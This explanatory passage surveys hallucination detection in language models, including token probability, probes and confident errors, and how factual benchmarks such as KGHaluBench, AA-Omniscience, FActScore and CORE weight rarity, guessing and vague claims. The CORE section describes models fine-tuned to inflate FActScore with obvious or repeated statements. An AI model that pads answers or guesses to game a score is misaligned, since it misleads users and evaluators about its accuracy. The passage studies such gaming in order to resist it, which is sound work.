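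The main alternative is to draw several answers and check whether they agree in meaning. Gabriel and Wang drew ten answers per question, grouped them with a program that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and measured how many agreed with the model's main answer. They compared the methods on 1,000 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

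| Measure of confidence | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement among ten further answers | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The first token did at least as well as agreement, but its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its main advantage is that it requires one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly capture the same uncertainty.

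PopQA has many questions about little-known subjects, and the models answered 24% of them correctly, compared with 59% on TriviaQA. The higher AUROC on PopQA fits the earlier finding by Cheang and colleagues that models spread their probability over many names when they have no information about the subject. So token probability is most useful for rare entities when the question is short and the model spreads its probability in this way.

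### Probes that read internal states

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a token from a model's internal representation of it, in this case whether the token is part of an invented detail. In principle, it can use any signal of unfamiliarity inside the model, including those that don't show up in the output probabilities. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented details as the model writes.

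To get many long answers with labelled entities, the researchers asked models for detailed replies on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

The simplest probe computes

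p = σ(w · h + b)

for each token. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token in a late layer of the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score for an entity is the highest score among its tokens. Training puts increasing weight on this maximum, because an error may sit in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. A second version of the probe also trains small additions to the model itself, known as LoRA adapters, which improve detection but can slightly change what the model writes.

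The table compares the AUROC of the two probes with that of three uncertainty measures. Semantic entropy draws several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. LongFact and HealthBench have long answers, and the probes' training included no HealthBench questions.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
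|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On TriviaQA, where answers are short, plain entropy was slightly better than the simple probe for the smaller Llama. On long answers it was much worse. We would expect this if token probability is a poorer warning in running text because the same idea can be worded in many ways. These comparisons include only entities, so a detector can't score better by separating names from function words, as it can on HalluEntity.

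A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the larger Llama's LongFact answers, the best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities at a cutoff where it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 15 of them false, the probe would flag about 11 of the false ones and 8 or 9 of the true ones. Perplexity, at the same false alarm rate, would catch only 4 or 5 of the false ones. If only 2 of the 100 were false, almost nine in ten of the probe's flags would be mistakes.

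The labels are another weak point, especially for rare names. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 80.6% and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A true name that appears only in one scanned obituary may well be labeled "not enough information", which counts as hallucinated. A probe trained on such labels could learn to flag names because they are obscure, and a test that used the same kind of label would count those flags as correct.

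Probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. So they can't depend entirely on signals internal to the model that wrote the text, and may partly detect the kinds of detail that models tend to invent. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

The researchers also used a probe to make models abstain. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the researchers stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold, its remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

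*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to prompt corrections instead. When a probe flags an entity in an answer by Gemma 3 12B, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the result, and the model is trained to get high scores. With the probes running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time, the system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Most of the reduction, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.

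### Confident errors

No cutoff on surprisal can catch a wrong name that the model gives almost all the probability. In the Nobel Prize example, "Murakami" had a probability of 95%, higher than most true names have in ordinary text. If each of the 100 most probable first tokens began a different name, and the 3% left after Murakami and Fosse were spread evenly over the other 98, first-token confidence would be about 0.92. A detector that flags the chemist's surname will miss this error.

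Confident errors also limit the AUROC a detector can reach. Suppose a share c of the errors have the same range of probabilities as correct answers, and the detector separates the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of A. Then

overall AUROC = 0.5 × c + A × (1 − c)

If c is 30%, even a detector that catches every other error perfectly can reach an AUROC of only 0.85. A detector that is moderately good at catching errors of every kind could also score 0.85, so the overall AUROC doesn't show how well a detector catches confident errors.

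*The Alignment Paradox* found that post-training makes such errors more common. They also occur on questions the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after an introduction that made errors more likely, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors.

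Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side of the cutoff. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Moving the cutoff to catch more errors would also flag more correct answers, many of which had low certainty even though the model had learned the fact.

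The same questions tended to produce confident errors under two different introductions, so the errors weren't just noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of the same size. But the researchers chose introductions that would cause mistakes, so the 10–40% range isn't an estimate of how often confident errors occur in normal use.

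Sampling several answers doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong one each time. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a more hopeful case, in which a small model answered a multiple-choice question with an entropy of zero but gave four different answers in five further attempts. These results can't come from the same distribution, because a token with a probability near 1 would come up almost every time. The further attempts presumably used different settings, so the case doesn't show that repeated sampling exposes errors to which the model assigns a probability near 1.

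Probing a model's internal states offers some help. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, trained probes specifically on confident errors about facts the model knew, but these beat general-purpose methods on such errors by only 1 to 5%. Probes for invented entities may also struggle when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because both names are real and familiar and only the connection between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and describe them as the main limitation of flagging entities one at a time.

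## How question benchmarks adjust for rare entities and guessing

Unlike a detector, which evaluates one name at a time, a benchmark combines a model's answers to many questions into one score. That score depends on how much the model has learned, but also on which entities the questions cover and how often the model guesses.

Suppose two models each correctly answer 80% of questions about well-known entities, 50% about moderately well-known ones and 20% about rare ones. They take different tests of 100 questions.

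| Entities | Accuracy of both models | Questions in the first test | Questions in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 80% | 60 | 10 |
| Moderately well known | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Rare | 20% | 10 | 60 |
| Total score | | 65% | 35% |

The model that takes the first test seems almost twice as good as the one that takes the second. A third model that beat both by 5 points in every band would score only 40% on the second test.

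The problem arises only when models take different tests, as when someone compares scores from different benchmarks, or when a benchmark generates new questions for each model so that developers can't train on them. Random selection makes the mix vary much less than in the table. But in a 150-question test where each question is equally likely to come from any of the three bands, the mix alone still typically moves a model's score by about 2 points.

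### Separate scores for each band

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for each popularity band. In the example, both models would get 80%, 50% and 20%, so neither would look better. Readers can also calculate a total for any mix of bands. With equal weight on each band, both models score 50%.

The Head-to-Tail benchmark (Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts its questions into difficulty bands by the popularity of the entity. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *KGHaluBench* that such bands can group questions of very different difficulty. An album's artist, for example, is usually better documented than its record label. If one test asks mostly about artists and another mostly about labels, their scores won't be comparable even if the albums are equally obscure.

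Dividing questions into popularity bands also means that each score is based on fewer questions. If a test has 100 questions about rare entities and a model answers 20% correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a 5-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance. The bands also depend on how popularity is measured, since the entities with the fewest page views are largely different from those with the fewest Wikidata statements.

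### Weighting by difficulty in KGHaluBench

KGHaluBench gives each question its own difficulty score instead of putting it in a band. It picks entities at random from Wikidata, favouring less common types, such as paintings, so that people don't dominate. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A model with too little knowledge of the entity is supposed to say that it can't answer.

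Robertson and colleagues estimate an entity's popularity from seven statistics:

- page views from 2017 to 2025
- links to the entity from other sites
- neighbouring entities in Wikidata
- identifiers in external databases
- the length of its Wikipedia article
- Wikidata statements about it
- references supporting those statements

They adjust this estimate for the type of entity, because models may remember more about fictional characters than about paintings, which texts tend to describe only briefly. If any statistic is missing, the program picks another entity, so it would probably never pick an obscure chemist with no Wikipedia article.

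The other ingredient is the complexity of the question, which is based on how well models usually answer each kind of request. The difficulty score is

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Here Q is the average complexity of the three requested facts, P is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply difficulty changes. If α is 4 and Q is 0.6, an obscure entity with a popularity of 0.2 gives a difficulty of 0.83, and a famous one at 0.9 gives 0.23. When Q and P are equal, the difficulty is 0.5. The S-shaped curve, which comes from the statistics of exam scoring, separates questions of medium difficulty more than those at the extremes.

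The paper calculates each fact's weight from the average score models get on it. Taken literally, this would make easy facts count as complex, so the formula only makes sense if the calculation reverses the scale at some point.

The benchmark then adjusts the accuracy for a whole run of 150 questions:

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this run / average difficulty of all runs)

If a model scores 45% on a run that is 10% harder than average, its weighted accuracy is 49.5%. Within a run, a correct fact about an obscure painter still counts the same as one about Robin Williams, because the adjustment applies only to the total.

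A single multiplier can't fully correct for the mix either, because the factor needed varies by model. In the opening example, the score on the second test would have to rise by a factor of 1.86 relative to the first. A model that answers 95% of questions about well-known entities, 50% about moderately well-known ones and 5% about rare ones would score 72.5% on the first test and 27.5% on the second, so it would need a factor of 2.64. A multiplier can also produce impossible scores, since 90% on a run that is 20% harder than average becomes 108%. Neither problem matters much if the runs are similar in difficulty, but then little correction is needed.

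### Credit for abstaining

A model can earn up to three points per question, one for each correct fact. It gets one point if it abstains and none if its answer seems to be about the wrong entity. Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, each on ten runs of 150 questions. The table shows seven of the models. "Wrong entity" is the share of attempted answers that failed a comparison with the entity's Wikipedia description. The last column is the share of requested facts that were wrong or missing in the answers that passed this comparison.

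| Model | Weighted accuracy | Abstained | Wrong entity | Facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.4% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1% | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |

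Credit for abstaining strongly affects some of these scores. Llama 3.1 8B leads Gemma 2 9B by more than 9 points, but about 10 of Llama's points come from abstentions. Without them, the two models would be almost equal. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini have similar totals, but GPT-4.1 mini earned nearly all of its points from correct facts, while GPT-5 mini earned about a third of its points by declining half the questions.

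A program that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models, so a score of 30% isn't evidence of much knowledge. The scoring may still be reasonable, because a program that never answers may well be better than one that usually describes the wrong painter.

Larger models were better mainly at identifying the right entity. The share of answers about the wrong entity fell from about 55% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to about 12% for large proprietary ones, while wrong or missing facts fell only from about 52% to 27%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the larger models identify the right subject but still hallucinate the details. The claim about hallucination is too strong, because the benchmark also counts a fact as hallucinated when the answer leaves it out. For example, an accurate overview of Robin Williams would be counted as containing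 a hallucination if it didn't mention his children.

### Agreement with human judges

Nine master's and doctoral students checked the automatic grading. At the program's strictest threshold, they agreed with it 79.2% of the time on whether an answer described the right entity. But the program rejected about 27% of the answers that the students accepted, and each rejected answer gets zero points. A looser threshold reduced such rejections to about 5%, with 78.0% agreement overall, but about a third of the answers it accepted were about the wrong entity, according to the students. Robertson and colleagues prefer the looser threshold because an answer about the wrong entity will usually fail the later fact check.

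The check on individual facts agreed with the students more often, in 87.7% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which many earlier benchmarks used as a judge, reached 73.5% agreement on entities and 79.2% on facts. About one in eight judgements on individual facts differed from the students', so small differences between models' scores may come from the grader.

### Whether the difficulty weights are circular

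Robertson and colleagues learned their weights from about 35,700 answers by 34 models, so the weights describe what is hard for models. The benchmark then uses those weights to score models. This isn't circular if the aim is only to make different runs comparable. If every model does badly on paintings, a run with many questions about paintings is harder, whatever the reason. Exam boards similarly estimate a question's difficulty from how well pupils answer it.

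Using the weights as evidence that rarity makes questions hard would be circular. Models might fail on paintings because the paintings are obscure, because several have the same title or because Wikidata's entries are wrong, and the weights count all of these as difficulty. The weights also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, because that weakness is already part of the estimate.

A more serious problem is that the difficulty of a question can depend on the model's answer. When the program decides that a model has described the wrong entity, it replaces the complexity of the three requested facts with an average for that type of entity. The same question could therefore count as harder for one model than for another.

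The researchers tested the weights on questions held back from the calibration. Estimated difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.40 with models' scores, so questions rated harder tended to get lower scores, but with many exceptions. The scores on the held-back questions came from the same 34 models as the rest, so the test doesn't show how well the weights work for a new model. The weights may also become outdated as models learn more about rare entities.

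Weighting reduced the typical spread between a model's ten runs only slightly, from 2.57 points to 2.45. Even a perfect correction for the mix of bands might not do much better, because most of the variation comes from which questions a run happens to include within each band. For the 150-question test with three equally likely bands, such a correction would reduce the spread only from 4.1 points to 3.6. Averaging the ten runs helps far more, reducing the chance error in a model's unweighted score to about 0.8 points.

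### Penalties for wrong answers

Separate bands and difficulty weights don't adjust for guessing. If a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. In the chemist example, the best guess has a 0.4% chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score an average of four points more than one that always abstains, but it would also give an average of 996 false names.

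Kalai and colleagues think one reason hallucinations survive post-training is that benchmarks reward guessing. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much as long as developers also compete on benchmarks that favour guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

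A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer gets one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention gets zero, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if

p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 80%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.

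Credit for abstaining works in a similar way. If an abstention gets c points, the threshold becomes

p > (k + c) / (k + 1)

On KGHaluBench, the penalty k is zero and a model that abstains gets a third of the available points, so it gains by answering if it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. This is much more lenient than a penalty of 4.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions and adding it to existing benchmarks instead of creating separate hallucination tests. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error would cause, but that harm depends on the user and the task. A stated threshold is fair even if it is arbitrary, because a model can adjust to it, as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. If the threshold isn't stated, a high penalty favors models that abstain more often and a low penalty favors models that guess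 more often, so the ranking depends on a choice the models couldn't take into account.

The argument assumes that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 95% confident that Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize, it should still answer at any penalty below 19. A penalty can discourage guesses about an obscure chemist, but it has little effect on confident errors like this one.

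A penalty also doesn't correct for the mix of rare and well-known entities. With a penalty of 1, the equally good models in the opening example would score 30 and −30 if they answered everything. The gap between them doubles from 30 points to 60, because a wrong answer now scores two points less than a right one instead of one. If the models abstained whenever their chance of being right was 50% or less, they would score 36 and 6, and the gap would be 30 points again.

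None of the three remedies uses token surprisal. Popularity bands use information about the entity, KGHaluBench also uses other models' past scores, and penalties use only the grade of each answer. The p in the threshold formula is the probability that an answer is correct, which can be very different from the probability of its tokens. A model could use token probabilities to decide when to abstain, but the benchmark would still score only the resulting answer or abstention.

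### SimpleQA Verified with and without a penalty

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions, selected from the larger SimpleQA so that each has one unambiguous answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracies of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong name and an abstention count the same. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, Gemini 3 Pro would average 0.72 points per question if it had abstained on the other 27.9%, and about −0.40 if it had answered them all wrongly.

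*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty of 4 to these questions. The researchers tested three commercial systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without documents. Each system answered every question three times. The researchers didn't tell the systems about the penalty, so the results show how often the products abstain by default or under ordinary instructions, not whether they can adjust to a stated threshold.

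The collection had 1,000 documents, one for each question, but 18 documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers used those 18 questions to test whether systems that were supposed to rely on the documents would decline to answer. Any answer lost four points, even if it was correct. The last column below gives scores without this rule, with penalties only for wrong answers.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Score with penalty and trap | Score with penalty only |
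|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with documents | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI with documents | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CustomGPT.ai with documents | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.93 | −1.93 |

Gemini was the most accurate, but OpenAI's system overtook it under the penalty because it gave fewer wrong answers. Most of the final gap between them comes from the trap questions. Gemini answered these in 53 of 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were correct. OpenAI's system led at every penalty from 1 to 9, according to do Rosario and colleagues. Without the trap questions, Gemini would still lead at a penalty of 1, and OpenAI's system would overtake it at a penalty of about 2.

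OpenAI's lead over Gemini also narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product ranked last of the three systems on this measure. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers explicitly instructed the OpenAI and Gemini systems to decline when the documents had no answer, but a technical limitation prevented them from giving CustomGPT.ai's system the same instruction.

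GPT-5.4 without documents was right in 34% of the answers it gave, far below the 80% needed to break even with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer. It would have scored almost two points more per question by declining every question.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a larger benchmark with a built-in penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for an abstention. The total is on a scale from −100 to 100:

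net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so a model gains by answering if it is more than 50% confident. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Anthropic's models led because they had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did more because of their high accuracy.

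In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, although the models hadn't changed, just as a different mix of questions changed the total in the opening example. The benchmark also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

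The highest net scores on the updated version are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Its denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate differs from both the share of all questions the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong.

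The table compares two models on the updated version. The net scores, Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy are published, and the other values are calculated from them, with some rounding.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
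| Incorrect as a share of correct and incorrect answers | about 7% | about 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Score if the penalty were 4 | about 40 | about −20 |

Which model ranks first depends on the penalty. Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy, but Carbon has a higher net score and would lead by about 60 points with a penalty of 4.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated 4.2% of the time on factual questions. Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon at its high setting, and 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. The 4.2% may come from another setting of Carbon. The rate is a share of the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly, not of all questions, as the report implies. Voss describes Carbon as answering at least 45% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 4.2% would mean that it got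 at most 2.3% of all questions wrong.

The denominator can also make a better model look worse. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Another answers 10 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 80, for a rate of 10 out of 90, or 11%. The second model gave twice as many wrong answers, but its rate is much lower because it declined so many questions. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

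Two versions of Claude Fable show how the net score balances accuracy against errors. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% for Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about an additional 1.8% of the questions right and an additional 1.8% wrong, so the net scores were the same. Fable 5.1 would score slightly higher than Fable 5 if wrong answers carried no penalty, and about 5 points lower if the penalty were 4.

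The company's overall ranking of models doesn't use the net score. According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Under this weighting, how confident a model must be for a guess to raise its score varies by model. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declines the rest, would lose about 0.3 points on the index if it guessed on a further 10% and got half of those right. Its accuracy would rise by 5 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to about 26%. A weaker model that starts with 30% correct and 7% wrong would gain about 0.1 points from the same guesses, because its hallucination rate would rise only from 10% to about 18%.

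## How scores for long answers weight specific claims

A short question has one answer to grade, but a biography can contain dozens of separate claims, some true and some false. The usual score is the share of claims that are true. A model can raise that share by getting more names, dates and places right, or by leaving such details out.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this kind of grading. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and a second group checked the statements against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. (HalluEntity, the test of detectors on single words and phrases,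 takes its biographies and labels from this project.)

The score for one biography is its factual precision, and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it writes. People the model declines to write about are left out of the average.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. All three did worse on rarer people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and Perplexity's fell by half even with search. The two 2022 studies of short questions had found that accuracy depended much less on rarity when a model could look things up. But a biography needs many facts, and a search for an obscure person may find only a few of them.

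Claims near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies start with facts that are common in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the automatic score is better for comparing models than for judging a single claim.

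### Why vague answers score well

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so "She is a person" counts as much as the name of her school. Min and colleagues state this equal weighting as an assumption, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method.

Suppose a model writes ten specific claims about a chemist called Harold and gets three right, for a score of 30%. If it adds 20 true statements such as "Harold had a career" and "Harold was known to some people", its score rises to 77% (23 of 30), though the reader learns nothing more about Harold.

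The score also doesn't account for how much a model writes. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's averaged 46. Vicuna therefore gave about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones per biography, while Alpaca gave about 7 supported and 10 unsupported. Which model is better depends on whether the reader can check the claims.

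A penalty for short answers wouldn't solve the problem, because padding makes an answer longer.

### How CORE selects claims

Between splitting an answer into claims and checking them, *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that removes repeated and obvious claims.

The method first uses an entailment model, a program that tests whether one statement follows from another, to compare every pair of claims. If "She studied at the University of Turin" and "She went to university" both appear, the second follows from the first, so the final set can include only one of them. The same model checks that the claims follow from the sentences they came from, because the program that splits the text into claims can make mistakes. A chosen minimum share of the selected claims must pass this check.

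Each claim then gets a weight based on how unlikely it is for an arbitrary subject of that kind. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of nearly empty statements, which they call bleached claims, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X has some abilities". The weight of a claim c is

weight(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where h runs over the bleached claims. The minimum means that a claim gets a low weight if any one of them makes it likely. Finally, an optimisation program finds the permitted set of claims with the largest total weight.

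Suppose an answer makes two claims. Given the bleached claims, "She is a person" has a probability of 99% and "She studied at the University of Turin" has a probability of 1 in 4,096. With base-2 logarithms, their weights are 0.01 bits and 12 bits. CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight so that obvious claims fall below zero. If the constant is 0.1, the weights become −0.09 and 11.9, and the best set contains only the claim about Turin. If she studied there, the old and new scores are both 100%. If she didn't, the old score is 50% and the new one is 0.

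As an additional safeguard against obvious claims, CORE uses a second entailment model to cap the weight of any claim that follows from a bleached claim. The printed formula for this cap is reversed and would remove nearly every claim that *doesn't* follow from one, but the text makes the intention clear.

The optimisation can also lower the score of answers that cover several possibilities. If a model writes that a coin landed heads and tails, the list of claims may include "heads", "tails" and the combination. One of the first two must be true, so the old score gives some credit. The combination has a very large weight because it is almost impossible, so CORE selects it alone and the score is 0. A model that gives two birthplaces for the same person could lose credit in the same way.

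CORE uses the weights only to choose which claims to check, and then counts every selected claim equally. "She was a European scientist" isn't obvious enough for CORE to remove, so unless a more specific claim replaces it, the statement earns as much credit as the name of a laboratory. CORE therefore removes the reward for saying almost nothing, but a fairly vague answer can still get a high score.

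The list of bleached claims can also hide errors. It includes "X is famous" and "X is a star", which aren't true of most people. If a model called the obscure chemist famous, CORE would drop the claim, and the error wouldn't lower the model's score.

### Models trained to state the obvious

Jiang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning two models to exploit the old score. One set of training examples taught them to write sentences such as "Adil Rami has certain abilities" about Rami, a French footballer. The other taught them to repeat one easy fact, such as that he plays football, in many wordings.

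| Model and style of biography | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies by making statements that would fit almost anyone. With CORE, it scored less than 1%. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

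In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then added sentences from the fine-tuned models. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough to give the altered biographies a higher FActScore than the originals. With CORE, the altered biographies never scored higher than the originals.

CORE made little difference to the scores of Mistral's ordinary biographies. Scores were still mostly lower for rarer people, so vague claims don't explain the drop. CORE matters most when developers train a model to score highly, because the model could then learn the same tricks.

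These tests show that CORE resists two kinds of padding. The researchers didn't collect human judgements, so the tests don't establish whether CORE ranks ordinary answers as people would.

### Claim surprisal and token surprisal

CORE weights each claim by a kind of surprisal, which a separate model estimates for the claim as a whole. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to estimate how likely one statement is given another. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities that the answering model gave its tokens.

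The two kinds of surprisal can be very different. In the Nobel Prize example, the wrong name, Murakami, had almost no token surprisal. But someone who knew only that Murakami is a person would think it very unlikely that he won that prize in that year. The claim should therefore have a large weight, and the grader would check it and mark it wrong.

In CORE, a large weight means that a claim is unlikely to be true of an arbitrary person, not that it is false. The right school and a wrong one are both unlikely in this sense, so they would have similar weights. The grader judges whether the claim is true.

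### Importance to the question

A claim can be specific without mattering to the person who asked. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long answer about how many planets the solar system has. If the answer says nine but gets most other details right, it still has high factual precision, because the wrong number is only one claim among many.

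Their metrics, called VITAL, have GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without considering whether it is true. One metric is factual precision for the vital claims alone:

vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims

Another metric flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. Neither metric can detect a missing fact, so a third uses a list, drawn from source documents, of facts that a good answer needs and measures how many of the vital ones the answer covers.

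To test the metrics, the researchers collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had the model write two new versions of each answer. One left out the most important fact and the other made it false. For example, the false version of an answer about Geronimo changed his tribe from Apache to Sioux. The table gives the results for questions with a single answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact made false |
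|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
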